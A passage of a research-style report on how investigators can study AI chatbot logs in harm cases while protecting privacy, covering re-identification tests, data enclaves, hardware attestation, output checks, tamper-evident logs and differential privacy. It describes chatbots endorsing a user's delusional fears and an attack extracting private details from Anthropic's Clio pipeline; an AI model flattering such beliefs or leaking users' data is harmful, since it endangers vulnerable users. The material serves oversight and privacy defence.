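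Targeted rewriting has had the best results so far. Li and colleagues first used a model with web search to list the details that could reveal each of their 53 identifiable interviewees. A second model then rewrote only the passages containing those details, and automated checks selected the version that revealed least. Depending on the models used, an attacker could still identify zero to seven of the 53, compared with 26 to 40 after ordinary masking.

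The rewritten transcripts kept 72 to 76 percent of the information the researchers tested for, while masked ones kept about 96 percent. Replacing words at random prevented every identification at the strictest setting, but left none of the information. Losing a quarter of the information might be acceptable in a study of how people feel about AI, but in an investigation of a death, the lost details could include the user's age or the order of events.

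### Why private chats may be safer

These experiments probably overstate the risk to an ordinary chatbot user. Wen and Li chose people who had publicised their own identities, and 57 percent of them were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors. The two researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate for the general population. The same limitation applies to another test by Lermen and colleagues, in which an agent identified 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. All 338 had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, and people trying to stay anonymous probably reveal less, even though the researchers removed the links for the test.

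People also reveal more identifying detail in an interview than in most questions to a chatbot. Anthropic's interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result. When someone asks ChatGPT how to remove a wine stain, the question contains almost nothing an attacker could use to identify them.

The few tests on real chats had more modest results. Ko and colleagues started with 1,916 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people and used a model to select 30 that touched on private matters. After they masked the direct identifiers, an agent with web search correctly named one person. The clues included a research topic and publications, so this person also had a public record of their work.

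An attacker who already has some of a user's other chats can identify that user more easily. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), Pham, Sheils and colleagues studied services that pass messages to an AI company without the user's name, and tested whether the company could recognise the user from earlier chats under that name. In WildChat, they correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10 percent of the users whose earlier chats they had. Among about 30 programmers using coding assistants, the figure was between 50 and 75 percent. Rewriting the messages made little difference, partly because one recognisable conversation is enough to identify a user.

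At these settings, the method also wrongly matched up to 10 percent of people who were not in the earlier records. Suppose a collection contains chats from 1,000 people who are in those records and 5,000 who are not. At the highest error rate, the method would correctly match about 100 people and wrongly match about 500, so most of its matches would be false.

But the company would not need this method for a log from its own servers, because it could search its records for an unusual sentence from the log and find the account. Removing names therefore can't reliably hide a ChatGPT user's identity from OpenAI, though it can help hide a donor's identity from strangers.

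### Why harm cases may be riskier

None of these experiments used logs from people who had come to harm, and such people may be easier to identify than most chatbot users. A death can lead to an obituary, an inquest, news reports and a lawsuit, which give an attacker more public details to compare with the log. Court filings may also quote the chats word for word. If a de-identified log contained a sentence that the Raine family's complaint quotes, a reader could identify Adam Raine by searching for it, even if the names and dates had been changed.

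Publicity can make previously safe data identifiable. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a public authority that released statistics about a programme for three years but refused to in the fourth year. By then, fewer people were taking part, and a high-profile event had drawn media reports and made others keen to identify the participants.

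Logs in harm cases are also much longer than the interviews. An AgentDoxx interviewee's answers come to about 800 words. If the brother wrote half of the 3,000 messages in his log, at 20 words each, he wrote 30,000 words. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect of extra detail by splitting each person's Reddit posts about films into two profiles and trying to match them. At a setting where 90 percent of the matches were correct, they matched 3.1 percent of people whose profiles shared one film and 48.1 percent of those whose profiles shared ten or more. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for 11 weeks will probably mention far more than ten things that other people know about them.

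Those other people may be the greater danger. A colleague who knew that the brother taught chemistry, drove home past a certain street and went into hospital in the spring could recognise him without searching the web. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker who knows three facts about a person could learn about them. After a commercial tool had removed identifiers from a set of medical case descriptions, 74 percent of the original information was still exposed. The cases came from exam questions, and the attacker's job was easier because the three facts were taken from the cases themselves. The 74 percent measures how much information leaked, not how many people could be named.

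The evidence doesn't support a single re-identification rate for chat logs. A short, impersonal chat by someone with no public profile probably carries little risk of being traced to them once direct identifiers are removed. It would be reasonable to treat a long log from a publicised death as identifiable until a test gives good reason to think otherwise.

### Testing logs before sharing them

The ICO's guidance describes a "motivated intruder" test of whether a reasonably competent person who wanted to identify someone could do so. The intruder can use the internet, press archives and AI chatbots, and can question people who may know more. The guidance has been under review since June 2025, but the test suits chat logs well.

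A hypothetical research team has 200 donated logs and wants to give de-identified copies to ten universities. It should first decide which attackers to test against, because a log may be safe from one attacker but not another.

| Attacker | What they start with | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | The log and an AI agent with web search | Naming the user |
| Journalist | The same, plus news reports and court filings about similar cases | Naming the user or a relative |
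| Acquaintance | Three facts that a colleague or neighbour would know | Picking the user's log out of the 200 |

The testers should be people who did not prepare the logs. A referee outside the test keeps the list of real names and checks the testers' answers against it. The studies of Anthropic's interviews had no such list. The referee should record both wrong and right names and then delete them, and nobody should contact the people named. The donors need to have agreed to the test, because it is a deliberate attempt to identify them.

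The team should test all 200 logs if it can afford to, because a random sample could easily miss the few that identify someone, as it could when checking redactions. Running each of three models four times on each log would take 2,400 attempts and cost between $1,200 and $9,600 at the prices Li and Lermen's team paid, or more if the logs are long.

The test can leak the logs. An agent may send details from a conversation to a search engine, and a commercial model's owner receives whatever the testers give the model. The team can avoid sharing logs with the model's owner by running a strong open-weight model on its own computers. To limit what reaches the search engine, a person could approve each search, but this would be slow and would make the simulated attacker weaker than a real one.

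The team also needs a stopping rule, because the same search can produce different names each time. Without one, a team eager to share its data might stop after one unsuccessful attempt. Li repeated the searches until no new match had "very high" confidence. The team could commit in advance to at least four rounds with each model and continue until a full round identifies nobody new. It should also decide beforehand what result would prevent sharing. One correct identification by any attacker should rule out a public release, even if the average success rate is low, because a real attacker needs only one model that works.

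If a log fails the test, the team can rewrite the passages that revealed who the user was and test it again, leave it out, or let researchers read it only in a controlled environment. In any case, the team should tell the donor the result, since they may want to withdraw.

A log that can't be traced to a person in today's tests may become traceable as models improve. On the 143 AgentDoxx interviews, before any added defence, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42.0 percent of people and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95.1 percent. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model, so progress explains only part of the gap. New public information can also make a log easier to trace. Li did not count one scientist among the six matches because the paper seemed to be still under review, but anyone may be able to make that match once the paper appears.

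The ICO recommends a new assessment when new attacks or relevant datasets appear, and before anyone else gets access. For chat logs, the team should also repeat the test after a major model release, and after any news report or court filing about one of the users. If a log then fails, the team can ask the ten universities to delete it, but it can't recall a file the public has already downloaded.

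## Reading logs inside a controlled environment

Researchers can study a log without having their own copy of it. In a data enclave, approved researchers read sensitive records on a computer system that someone else controls, and they take away only results that a reviewer has checked. If a log turns out to identify someone, the operator can cut off access to it at once, instead of asking every university with a copy to delete it.

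"Secure enclave" can also mean a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that hides data from the computer's operator and can prove which program is running. It mainly restricts the operator, whereas a data enclave mainly restricts researchers. When an AI company offers access through a "secure enclave", researchers should ask which kind it means.

### The Five Safes

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a data enclave called the Secure Research Service, which had 868 active projects in July 2026. The service follows the Five Safes, a framework that breaks a decision about access into five questions. The questions below are adapted from *The Five Safes*, a guide to the framework, and the last column applies them to chat logs.

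| | Question | ONS's rule | A possible rule for chat logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this use of the data lawful and ethical? | Research must benefit the public | Allow a study of replies to people who fear being followed, but not one that trains a rival chatbot |
| People | Can the researchers be trusted? | Training and accreditation | The same, plus support for people who read about suicide all day |
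| Data | Could the data identify someone? | De-identified before access | Codes for names and number plates, with ages and intervals kept |
| Settings | Does the place prevent misuse and mistakes? | Approved locations, and a safe room for some data | A supervised room without phones |
| Outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Staff check results before release | The same, including every quotation |

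*Using the Five Safes* recommends judging the answers to the framework's five questions together. For example, a log with its real dates might be acceptable in a supervised room but not on a researcher's laptop.

An application to ONS goes through checks on feasibility and ethics, approval by whoever owns the data, and accreditation by the UK Statistics Authority. ONS then creates the researchers' accounts and loads the data. In the year to September 2026, ONS took an average of 56 working days to approve a project, including time waiting for applicants to answer questions, and another 33 to supply the data, or about 18 weeks in total. Half of the projects had their data within 17 working days of approval, so a few very slow ones must have raised the 33-day average.

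*Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) reports that many researchers believed the process takes over 12 months and often didn't understand its stages. Rules also differ between enclaves. *Understanding the barriers researchers face in accessing sensitive data* (van Hemert, 2025) describes a study that used two enclaves accredited under the same UK law, one of which allowed things the other did not.

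### Meta's two enclaves

The Meta Content Library gives researchers access to public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It contains no private chats, but it shows what happens when researchers have to study a company's data in an enclave. They can use an enclave run by the Social Media Archive (SOMAR) at the University of Michigan or one run by Meta.

*Coming to Terms with the Meta Content Library and Its Limitations* (Bruns, 2026) describes how researchers log in to the university's enclave. They connect to a private network, confirm their identity twice, open a remote Windows computer, use that to open a remote Linux computer, and start a programming notebook there. The system was slow and let researchers export little. Since March 2026, SOMAR has charged new users $1,000 plus $371 a month, or $5,452 for the first year. SOMAR's *FAQ* says researchers must submit results at least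 ten business days before they need them.

Researchers open Meta's own enclave in a web browser, and Meta's *Secure computing platforms* says the computing is free. But Meta deletes everything in researchers' working folders on the first of each month. Bruns and Vodden, who study social media at Queensland University of Technology, say this severely obstructs studies of change over time.

Researchers in either enclave can write programs to search and count posts, but they have no tools for labelling text by hand. The enclaves are also cut off from the web, so researchers can't send posts to a commercial language model. These limits would cause more trouble with chat logs, which researchers need to read closely. Moore and colleagues, who used Google's Gemini to label messages, would have needed a model that runs locally, and ONS does not let researchers import one.

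### Missing posts and missing users

A secure enclave can still contain incomplete data. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested this in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* by creating an Instagram account and a TikTok account and recording every post each app recommended during an election campaign. They collected over 4,000 posts and looked for them in the companies' research systems. About 50 percent of the Instagram posts and 75 percent of the TikTok posts were available. The companies gave no reasons for individual gaps.

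The Instagram figure mostly reflects a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the minimum to 100, which would exclude only 2.5 percent of the same posts. On TikTok, 23 percent of the posts had disappeared from the app itself by March 2025, which probably explains most of the gap there. Only 54 percent of political posts were still online, compared with 79 percent of the others, so a study of the remaining posts would underestimate how much political content users had seen.

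The research systems also left out most of the data that accompanied each post, including what appeared to be labels for fact-checks, content warnings and AI-generated material. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an extract with the messages but not the safety scores.

A missing group of users can change a published result. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis of the Facebook dataset after the omitted users, about half of the company's US users, were restored. The estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10 to 7 percent. The mistake had made Facebook look worse, so an incomplete extract doesn't prove that a company was protecting itself. Even the corrected figure was nearly three times the 2.5 percent found in a representative sample, because the dataset included only links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times. This rule, which Facebook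 had disclosed, distorted the result more than the mistake did.

### How a hardware enclave proves what it is running

Suppose that OpenAI agrees to let a university analyse encrypted logs on computers rented from a cloud company. OpenAI wants to be sure that the computers will run only the agreed program, and that the cloud company's staff can't read the logs. Remote attestation lets OpenAI check the program before it sends the key that decrypts them. On AMD's chips, which Shen and Qin (2026) describe in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, the process works roughly like this:

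1. OpenAI and the university inspect the program and calculate its hash, known as its "measurement".
2. The cloud company starts the program in a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the chip encrypts. A security processor inside the chip measures what has been loaded.
3. OpenAI sends a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement, the machine's settings, the version of the chip's internal software and the random number.
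5. OpenAI checks that the signature traces back to AMD and that the measurement matches the one from step 1.
6. If everything matches, OpenAI sends the key.

The signature doesn't show that the program is free of flaws. If the agreed program has a flaw that leaks names, the enclave will still run it. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) points out that a full virtual machine keeps loading software after it starts, so a measurement of its initial state can become outdated.

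A genuine report can also come from a different machine than the one receiving the data. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that the user needs separate proof that the report comes from the machine receiving the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and that none prevented an attacker from showing the user a legitimate server's report while diverting the data to a compromised machine.

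### Attacks on hardware enclaves

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of secure enclaves. In October that year, The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including some with every security update. In some cases, these were the keys that sign attestation reports. The attack required physical access, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protections are not meant to stop such attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to stop exactly this kind of attack.

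Two attacks disclosed in 2026 needed no physical access. One, by researchers at ETH Zurich, let a malicious cloud operator read protected memory on AMD machines and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. In the other, Shen and Qin showed that an operator could forge reports on one generation of AMD chips. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a third attack, which forged evidence on Intel machines after the attackers briefly opened the server to install an inexpensive device. The paper lists data-centre staff, suppliers and governments with legal powers among those who could get physical access.

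An AI company that hosts the enclave in its own data centre has the access and expertise for such attacks. It may never attempt one, but a family suing the company can't treat an attestation report as conclusive. Machines in a building the company doesn't control would be safer. Even then, users have to trust the chip maker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the design can't rule out a manufacturer secretly helping a spy agency to issue false reports.

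Hardware enclaves are still worth using, because they make it much harder for an ordinary administrator or a thief with a stolen disk to read the logs.

### Using both kinds together

A university could run a data enclave on hardware-protected machines. The hardware would protect the logs from the cloud company's staff, and the enclave's rules would govern the researchers. Both would be needed, because researchers have to read the text on a screen, and the chip's encryption can't stop them from photographing it with a phone.

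The combination could also let investigators rerun one of the brother's exchanges from the invented case. They would need the version of the model he used, which OpenAI would not want to give away. His family might not want OpenAI to see which exchanges the investigators were testing. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* describes a design for parties who distrust each other like this. OpenAI could load the encrypted model and the investigators could load the encrypted log, after both had inspected the program that would use them. If OpenAI had kept the old model, the investigators could then run an exchange 100 times and count how often the chatbot endorsed his fear.

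### Checking results before they leave

Before researchers can publish a result, someone at the data enclave reviews it in an output check. Safe Researcher Training (2025), a British course, teaches people to check tables of counts for three problems, including low counts, such as a single 15-year-old in a table of users by age, and class disclosure, in which everyone in a group shares a trait. If a table shows that all 12 patients at a named clinic had delusions, anyone who knows that a colleague was a patient there learns that the colleague had them.

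The third problem is differencing, which means subtracting one table from another. Suppose researchers publish a table showing how many of the 41 users in a study described suicidal thoughts. One user then withdraws, and the researchers publish a corrected table.

| | Described suicidal thoughts | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 13 | 28 | 41 |
| Corrected table | 12 | 28 | 40 |
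| Difference | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the brother has told a colleague that he left the study, the colleague now knows that he described suicidal thoughts. Each table on its own would comply with UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, the rules of a university-run enclave for health data. The rules forbid counts of fewer than ten people, including zero, and every count in both tables is at least 12.

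Rounding, one of the methods in OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*, doesn't solve this case. Rounded to the nearest five, 13 becomes 15 and 12 becomes 10. A reader who sees the published count drop from 15 to 10, and knows that exactly one person left, can work out that the true count fell from 13 to 12. The reviewer has to compare the new table with everything the study has already released, and could delay the table until several more people have joined or left. Differential privacy addresses the same problem mathematically, by limiting how much any one person can affect a published figure.

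Some enclaves apply fixed rules, while most of the large British ones let researchers argue for an exception. According to *Quantitative Data*, a guide for people who check outputs, researchers who ask for one must show that the result is important and doesn't identify anyone. A program called SACRO can check many results as researchers produce them, though a person makes the final decision. Reviewers also look for deliberate attempts to evade the checks. HBS (2026), which gives researchers access to health data in Northern Ireland, investigates hidden cells and text coloured to match the background as possible breaches.

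A minimum count is a problem when researchers investigate a single incident. A table of the brother's 3,000 messages might have hundreds in every cell, but it describes only one person, so UK LLC's threshold of ten people would block it. An enclave that accepts single cases would need a different rule, for example that the user or his estate must approve the release of each finding in writing.

### Quotations and paraphrases

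Output checks were developed mainly for statistics, and reviewers have much less guidance on checking text. *Qualitative Data*, a companion guide for reviewers, says there are almost no guidelines for protecting people in quotations. UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for text data* warns that the risk of identification often comes from indirect identifiers.

Exact wording can identify someone even when it contains no personal details. Suppose a paper quotes three of the brother's messages and attributes them to "participant 12". He later sues OpenAI, and his lawyer files one of the messages in court. Anyone who searches for that message will find his name, and can then attribute the other two messages to him, along with everything else the paper reports about participant 12. A leak, or a court-ordered release like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case, would have the same effect.

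The reviewer should look for each proposed quotation in court filings and known leaks. Typing a whole quotation into a public search engine would disclose it, so it's better to search downloaded copies of these documents inside the enclave. The researchers can also avoid giving all of one person's quotations the same label, although readers then can't tell whether three alarming messages came from three people or one.

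Paraphrasing is usually safer than quoting, but it can change the evidence. If the brother wrote "the grey car breathes when I look away", researchers could write that he described a parked car as if it were alive. This keeps the strange idea but removes the searchable words. The chatbot's replies need more care, since the investigation may depend on them. "You're right to be afraid" endorses his belief, whereas "that sounds frightening" only acknowledges his distress, and calling both replies "supportive" would hide the difference. A second researcher should compare each paraphrase with the original inside the enclave. When the exact words matter, researchers can quote a phrase so common that it would match thousands of chats.

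### The brother's log in an enclave

Suppose the brother recovers and agrees to an investigation, and OpenAI loads his log into a university's data enclave. The investigator could read every message there and see what the chatbot's memory contained each week. If OpenAI supplied the hidden instructions, model versions and safety scores, the investigator could also check whether his fear that strangers were following him came from himself, a stored memory or the chatbot.

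But the investigator would see only what OpenAI had loaded. If it left out 300 of the 3,000 messages, the remaining 2,700 might still look like a complete log. Attestation wouldn't reveal the omission, because it identifies the program, not the records that should have been loaded. A hash of the loaded file wouldn't reveal it either, because the messages would already be missing when the hash was computed.

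Researchers can detect some gaps in the logs. A memory entry may refer to a conversation that isn't there, or the chatbot may answer a question that nobody seems to have asked. But a missing chat that the memory never mentioned would leave no such trace.

### Testing whether the extract is complete

The most thorough remedy has to begin before anything goes wrong. The company could give each message a fingerprint when it stores it, and make each fingerprint depend on the previous one:

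*fingerprint of message n = hash(fingerprint of message n − 1, message n, a random number)*

If the company later changed or left out message 1,200, the record would no longer match its fingerprints. The company could hide the change by recalculating all the fingerprints, so it would also have to send each account's latest one to an outside body, such as a regulator, every night. The random number prevents anyone from identifying a short message like "yes" by testing guesses against its fingerprint.

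When a user deletes a chat, the company could erase the text and random numbers but keep the fingerprints. An investigator would then know that 40 messages had disappeared in week 4, without being able to read them. The chain should also record each deletion request, so that the company can't present its own omissions as the user's deletions. It should cover the model version and hidden instructions too. A company could still leave out a message on the day it was written, but it would rarely know by then that the message would matter. The scheme can't help with conversations from before it started, which would include the brother's.

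For those, the investigator can compare the extract with the family's own copy. ONS has a procedure for bringing outside data into its enclave, and a chat log enclave would need one too. The sister's screenshots show 160 messages. If OpenAI had dropped 150 of the 3,000 at random, the chance that all 160 would still be in the extract is less than one in 4,000. If it had dropped only 30, the chance is about 19 percent, so a perfect match wouldn't rule out a small gap. It also wouldn't test the chats her brother had deleted, because she could photograph only what was still on his phone. A full export would be a much better test of the chats that remained.

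The two copies are easier to compare if they use the same message IDs. Bekavac and Mayer could look up TikTok videos by their original IDs, but Meta had replaced the IDs of Instagram posts, so they had to match those posts in several stages and check ambiguous cases by hand. Whoever de-identifies a chat log should keep a list matching the old IDs to the new ones and store it where the researchers can't access it.

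A neutral engineer could also extract the log, or watch an employee do it and record which databases the search covered. This would catch an honest mistake, such as forgetting to search the database of temporary chats, but it depends on the engineer learning about every place where the company keeps records.

To check whether chats are missing from a large sample of users, researchers could adapt Bekavac and Mayer's method and plant test conversations. They might use ordinary-looking accounts to hold 200 conversations in one month that describe being followed, then ask the company for every chat from that month in which someone describes this. If all 200 appear, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1.5 percent of similar chats are missing. The company must not be able to recognise the accounts, and creating them may break its terms of service unless it has agreed to the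 test in advance.

### Linking logs to medical and death records

A complete log still doesn't show what happened to the user outside the chat. A trusted intermediary can connect logs with medical or death records without giving the researchers names or reading the conversations itself:

1. The AI company sends the intermediary each user's name, date of birth and contact details, with a random code but no conversations.
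2. The hospital or death registry sends its own list of people and codes, with no medical details.
3. The intermediary matches the people and sends the enclave a list of paired codes.
4. The company and the hospital send their records directly to the enclave under the codes.
5. The enclave joins the records, and the intermediary deletes the names.

The AI company doesn't learn which of its users were ill, and the hospital doesn't learn which patients used the chatbot. UK LLC likewise keeps names and dates of birth out of its enclave, according to UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework*.

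Chatbot accounts are harder to match than patient records because people may give a false name or share an account. When the outcome is rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the results. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users died during a study. If the intermediary finds all 100 but also wrongly matches one in every 1,000 living users to somebody else's death record, it adds about 100 false deaths, so about half of the apparent deaths are mistakes. Researchers should ask for a measure of confidence in each match and repeat the analysis using only the matches with the highest confidence.

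Linkage can also be very slow. A British study called LAUNCHES linked national health records (IJPDS, 2026). Its team completed 39 forms, paid £55,650 for access and waited two and a half years for the data. Reusing the data for a second study required 44 more forms, nearly two years to get the first approvals and another 18 months to receive updated or new datasets. Adding an AI company to the process would probably not make it faster.

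The brother's case would be simpler. With his consent, his hospital could send the enclave his notes and admission date, labeled with the same code as his log, and the investigator could compare the doctors' entries with the conversations from the same weeks.

### Who should run the enclave

| | Company | University | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Meta's own enclave | SOMAR's enclave for Meta data | ONS's Secure Research Service |
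| What happens to researchers' files | Meta deletes all data in the working folder every month | Researchers remove posts deleted from Meta's platforms every 180 days | ONS can reopen a finished project with its files unchanged |
| Main advantage | Easy to use, with free computing | University staff run the enclave | Established rules and published waiting times |
| Main drawback for chat logs | The company under investigation controls both the records and the computers | Fees and slow software | Researchers can't import AI models |

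A company-run enclave is the weakest choice for investigating that company, because the company's staff may be able to see what researchers search for and the company can change the rules during a study. Having an independent body select the researchers helps only a little. Meta now uses CASD, a French data access centre, to review applications to its library, but Meta still operates one of the two enclaves and supplies the data for both.

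A university is more independent of the company, if it doesn't depend on the company's money. A public body is better placed to keep an enclave running for decades and let a second team repeat an analysis. But people tell chatbots about drug use, immigration problems and crimes, and some would be alarmed to learn that a government office held their conversations. The law that sets up a public enclave should stop the police and other departments from using it. Hardware protection would make unauthorized access harder, though perhaps not for a government that can order someone to open the server.

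A public body or an independent university seems the best host for logs from many users, with someone other than the AI company checking that the extract is complete. The brother's case needs much less. His 3,000 messages would fit on a single computer with no internet connection, in a locked room at a university or his hospital's research office.

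## Asking for counts and summaries instead of transcripts

To learn how often a chatbot endorses fears like the brother's, researchers need data on many users, but they don't have to read anyone's conversations. They could ask the company for just two numbers: how many users said last month that strangers were following them, and how often the chatbot agreed.

### Sending the question to the data

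The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the safety of medicines this way through its Sentinel System. The Center for Humane Technology cites Sentinel as a model for AI research because hospitals and insurers never have to hand over their patients' records. A typical study works like this:

1. Each organisation keeps its records in a common format, so that a heart attack has the same code everywhere.
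2. The FDA's researchers write a program to count, for example, the patients who had a heart attack within 30 days of starting a drug.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and checks the results.
4. The organisations return their totals, and the researchers combine them.

The center wants AI companies to build a shared query system so researchers can ask several of them the same question. Companies currently define distress differently, so nobody can tell whether one chatbot handles it better than another.

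Such a system would be harder to run for chatbots for two reasons. First, an AI company would be counting the faults of its own product, whereas an insurer reports on drugs that other companies make. Second, medical records contain diagnosis codes that a program can count, but nothing in a chat log marks a message as delusional, so a person or a language model has to read the text and decide.

### Letting a model read the chats

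Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, uses language models to produce counts and summaries of chats. According to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), a model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what its topic is, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar answers into clusters. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes descriptions that still contain private information. An analyst sees the descriptions and the size of each cluster, but not the chats.

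Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs only $48.81. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, it put 94 percent of them under the right broad topic, compared with 5 percent for guessing. But Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that this accuracy applies only to topics. The original tests didn't cover questions about the chatbot's behaviour or the user's emotions, the ones an investigator of harm would ask.

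In 2026 Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use the tool. Each team wrote its own questions, which Anthropic ran on about 250,000 conversations per team, and received only categories and percentages. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that the company could review the teams' work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and that the teams were free to publish unflattering results. However, Anthropic had chosen groups it already knew. It also removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of each team's clusters, and told the team why each time.

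The wording of the questions caused more trouble. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had misled the model, which nobody on the team could have confirmed by reading the chats.

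Questions about harm are especially easy to get wrong. If researchers ask what the chatbot did badly and don't allow the answer "nothing", the model will find a fault in every conversation. Anthropic adds that the descriptions tend to be uncharitable, so ordinary agreement with a user may appear as "uncritical sycophancy". It advises researchers who want to measure how common a harm is to sort conversations into fixed categories instead of using these clusters.

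Clio's privacy protections seem to work well in ordinary use. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and it identified nobody. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that recovered private details from up to 65 percent of synthetic medical chats. The figure was 2 percent when the copy ran on Claude models and analysed 100,000 chats. The paper argues that the Imperial audit doesn't rule out this attack. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. The disagreement is hard to settle because Clio's protections depend on how well its models follow instructions, and nobody can put a firm limit on what might leak.

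### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy does set a limit. It restricts how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes a particular person. A publishing method *M* satisfies differential privacy at the setting ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results *S*,

*Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]*

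and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Some versions also allow a small extra probability, δ, of exceeding the limit.

To publish a count this way, a company can add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks sharply at zero. If each user counts only once, adding or removing a person changes the true count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. When ε is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the chance of an error larger than *t* is e^(−t/2). The published count therefore has a 5 percent chance of being off by more than 2 × ln 20, or about 6.

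In 95 percent of cases, the reported count is within about 6 of the true count. If the true count is 2,000, an error of 6 is 0.3 percent and hardly matters. But a true count of 12 could be reported as 6 or 18, so a researcher who saw the reported count double from one year to the next couldn't tell whether anything had changed.

The noise also protects against differencing, because subtracting one published count from another no longer reveals one person's answer. But every further question uses up some of the protection. If the company keeps the total setting at 0.5 and researchers ask 20 questions, each question gets a setting of 0.025, and 95 percent of published counts will be within about 120 of the true count.

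Differential privacy can't help the sister confirm what happened to her brother, because it is designed to hide whether any one person is in the data. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that his case is among those the company counted. With the privacy parameter, epsilon, set to 0.5, a published count can multiply the odds by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, so it can't raise her estimate above about 62 percent.

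Google has applied the idea to chatbot conversations with a system called Urania (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Urania groups the conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group and skips the small ones. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes a group's description receives only the most common keywords, so it would have no conversation to reveal even if it failed to follow its instructions.

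Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini. They kept the total setting to 0.04 or less and left out clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. The study covers uses such as logos, floor plans and viral trends rather than harm, but it shows that the method works on a large scale.

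Its privacy guarantee covers each conversation rather than each user. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) points out that a user with many conversations can affect the results in many places. At a privacy setting of 0.04, one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.04. For a user with 50 conversations, the settings add up to 2, and that limit rises to about 7.4. Razeghi's solution is to cap each user's total contribution before adding the noise. This would protect people who talk to a chatbot every night, but it would also reduce their influence on the results, and they may be the most important users to count in a study of delusions.

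### When most of the alarms are false

Before a company can add noise to a count of conversations about suicide or delusions, it has to find those conversations, usually with a classifier. When they are rare, even a classifier that sounds accurate can produce a badly wrong count.

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations involve a user in crisis. A classifier finds 90 percent of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

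| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, or about 8 percent, are real cases. A company that published the number of flags would overstate the problem almost elevenfold.

If the company knows both error rates, it can correct the total:

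*true cases = (flagged − false-alarm rate × all conversations) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)*

Here that gives (10,890 − 10,000) ÷ 0.89, which is exactly 1,000. But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the result substantially. If the real rate were 1.05 percent and the company still believed it was 1 percent, the classifier would flag about 11,390 conversations and the formula would give 1,561 cases, an overestimate of more than 50 percent.

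### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated how many people show signs of distress in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

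In the first row, the share of users includes only those with explicit signs, but the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people and 0.07 percent about 560,000. Some users appear in more than one row.

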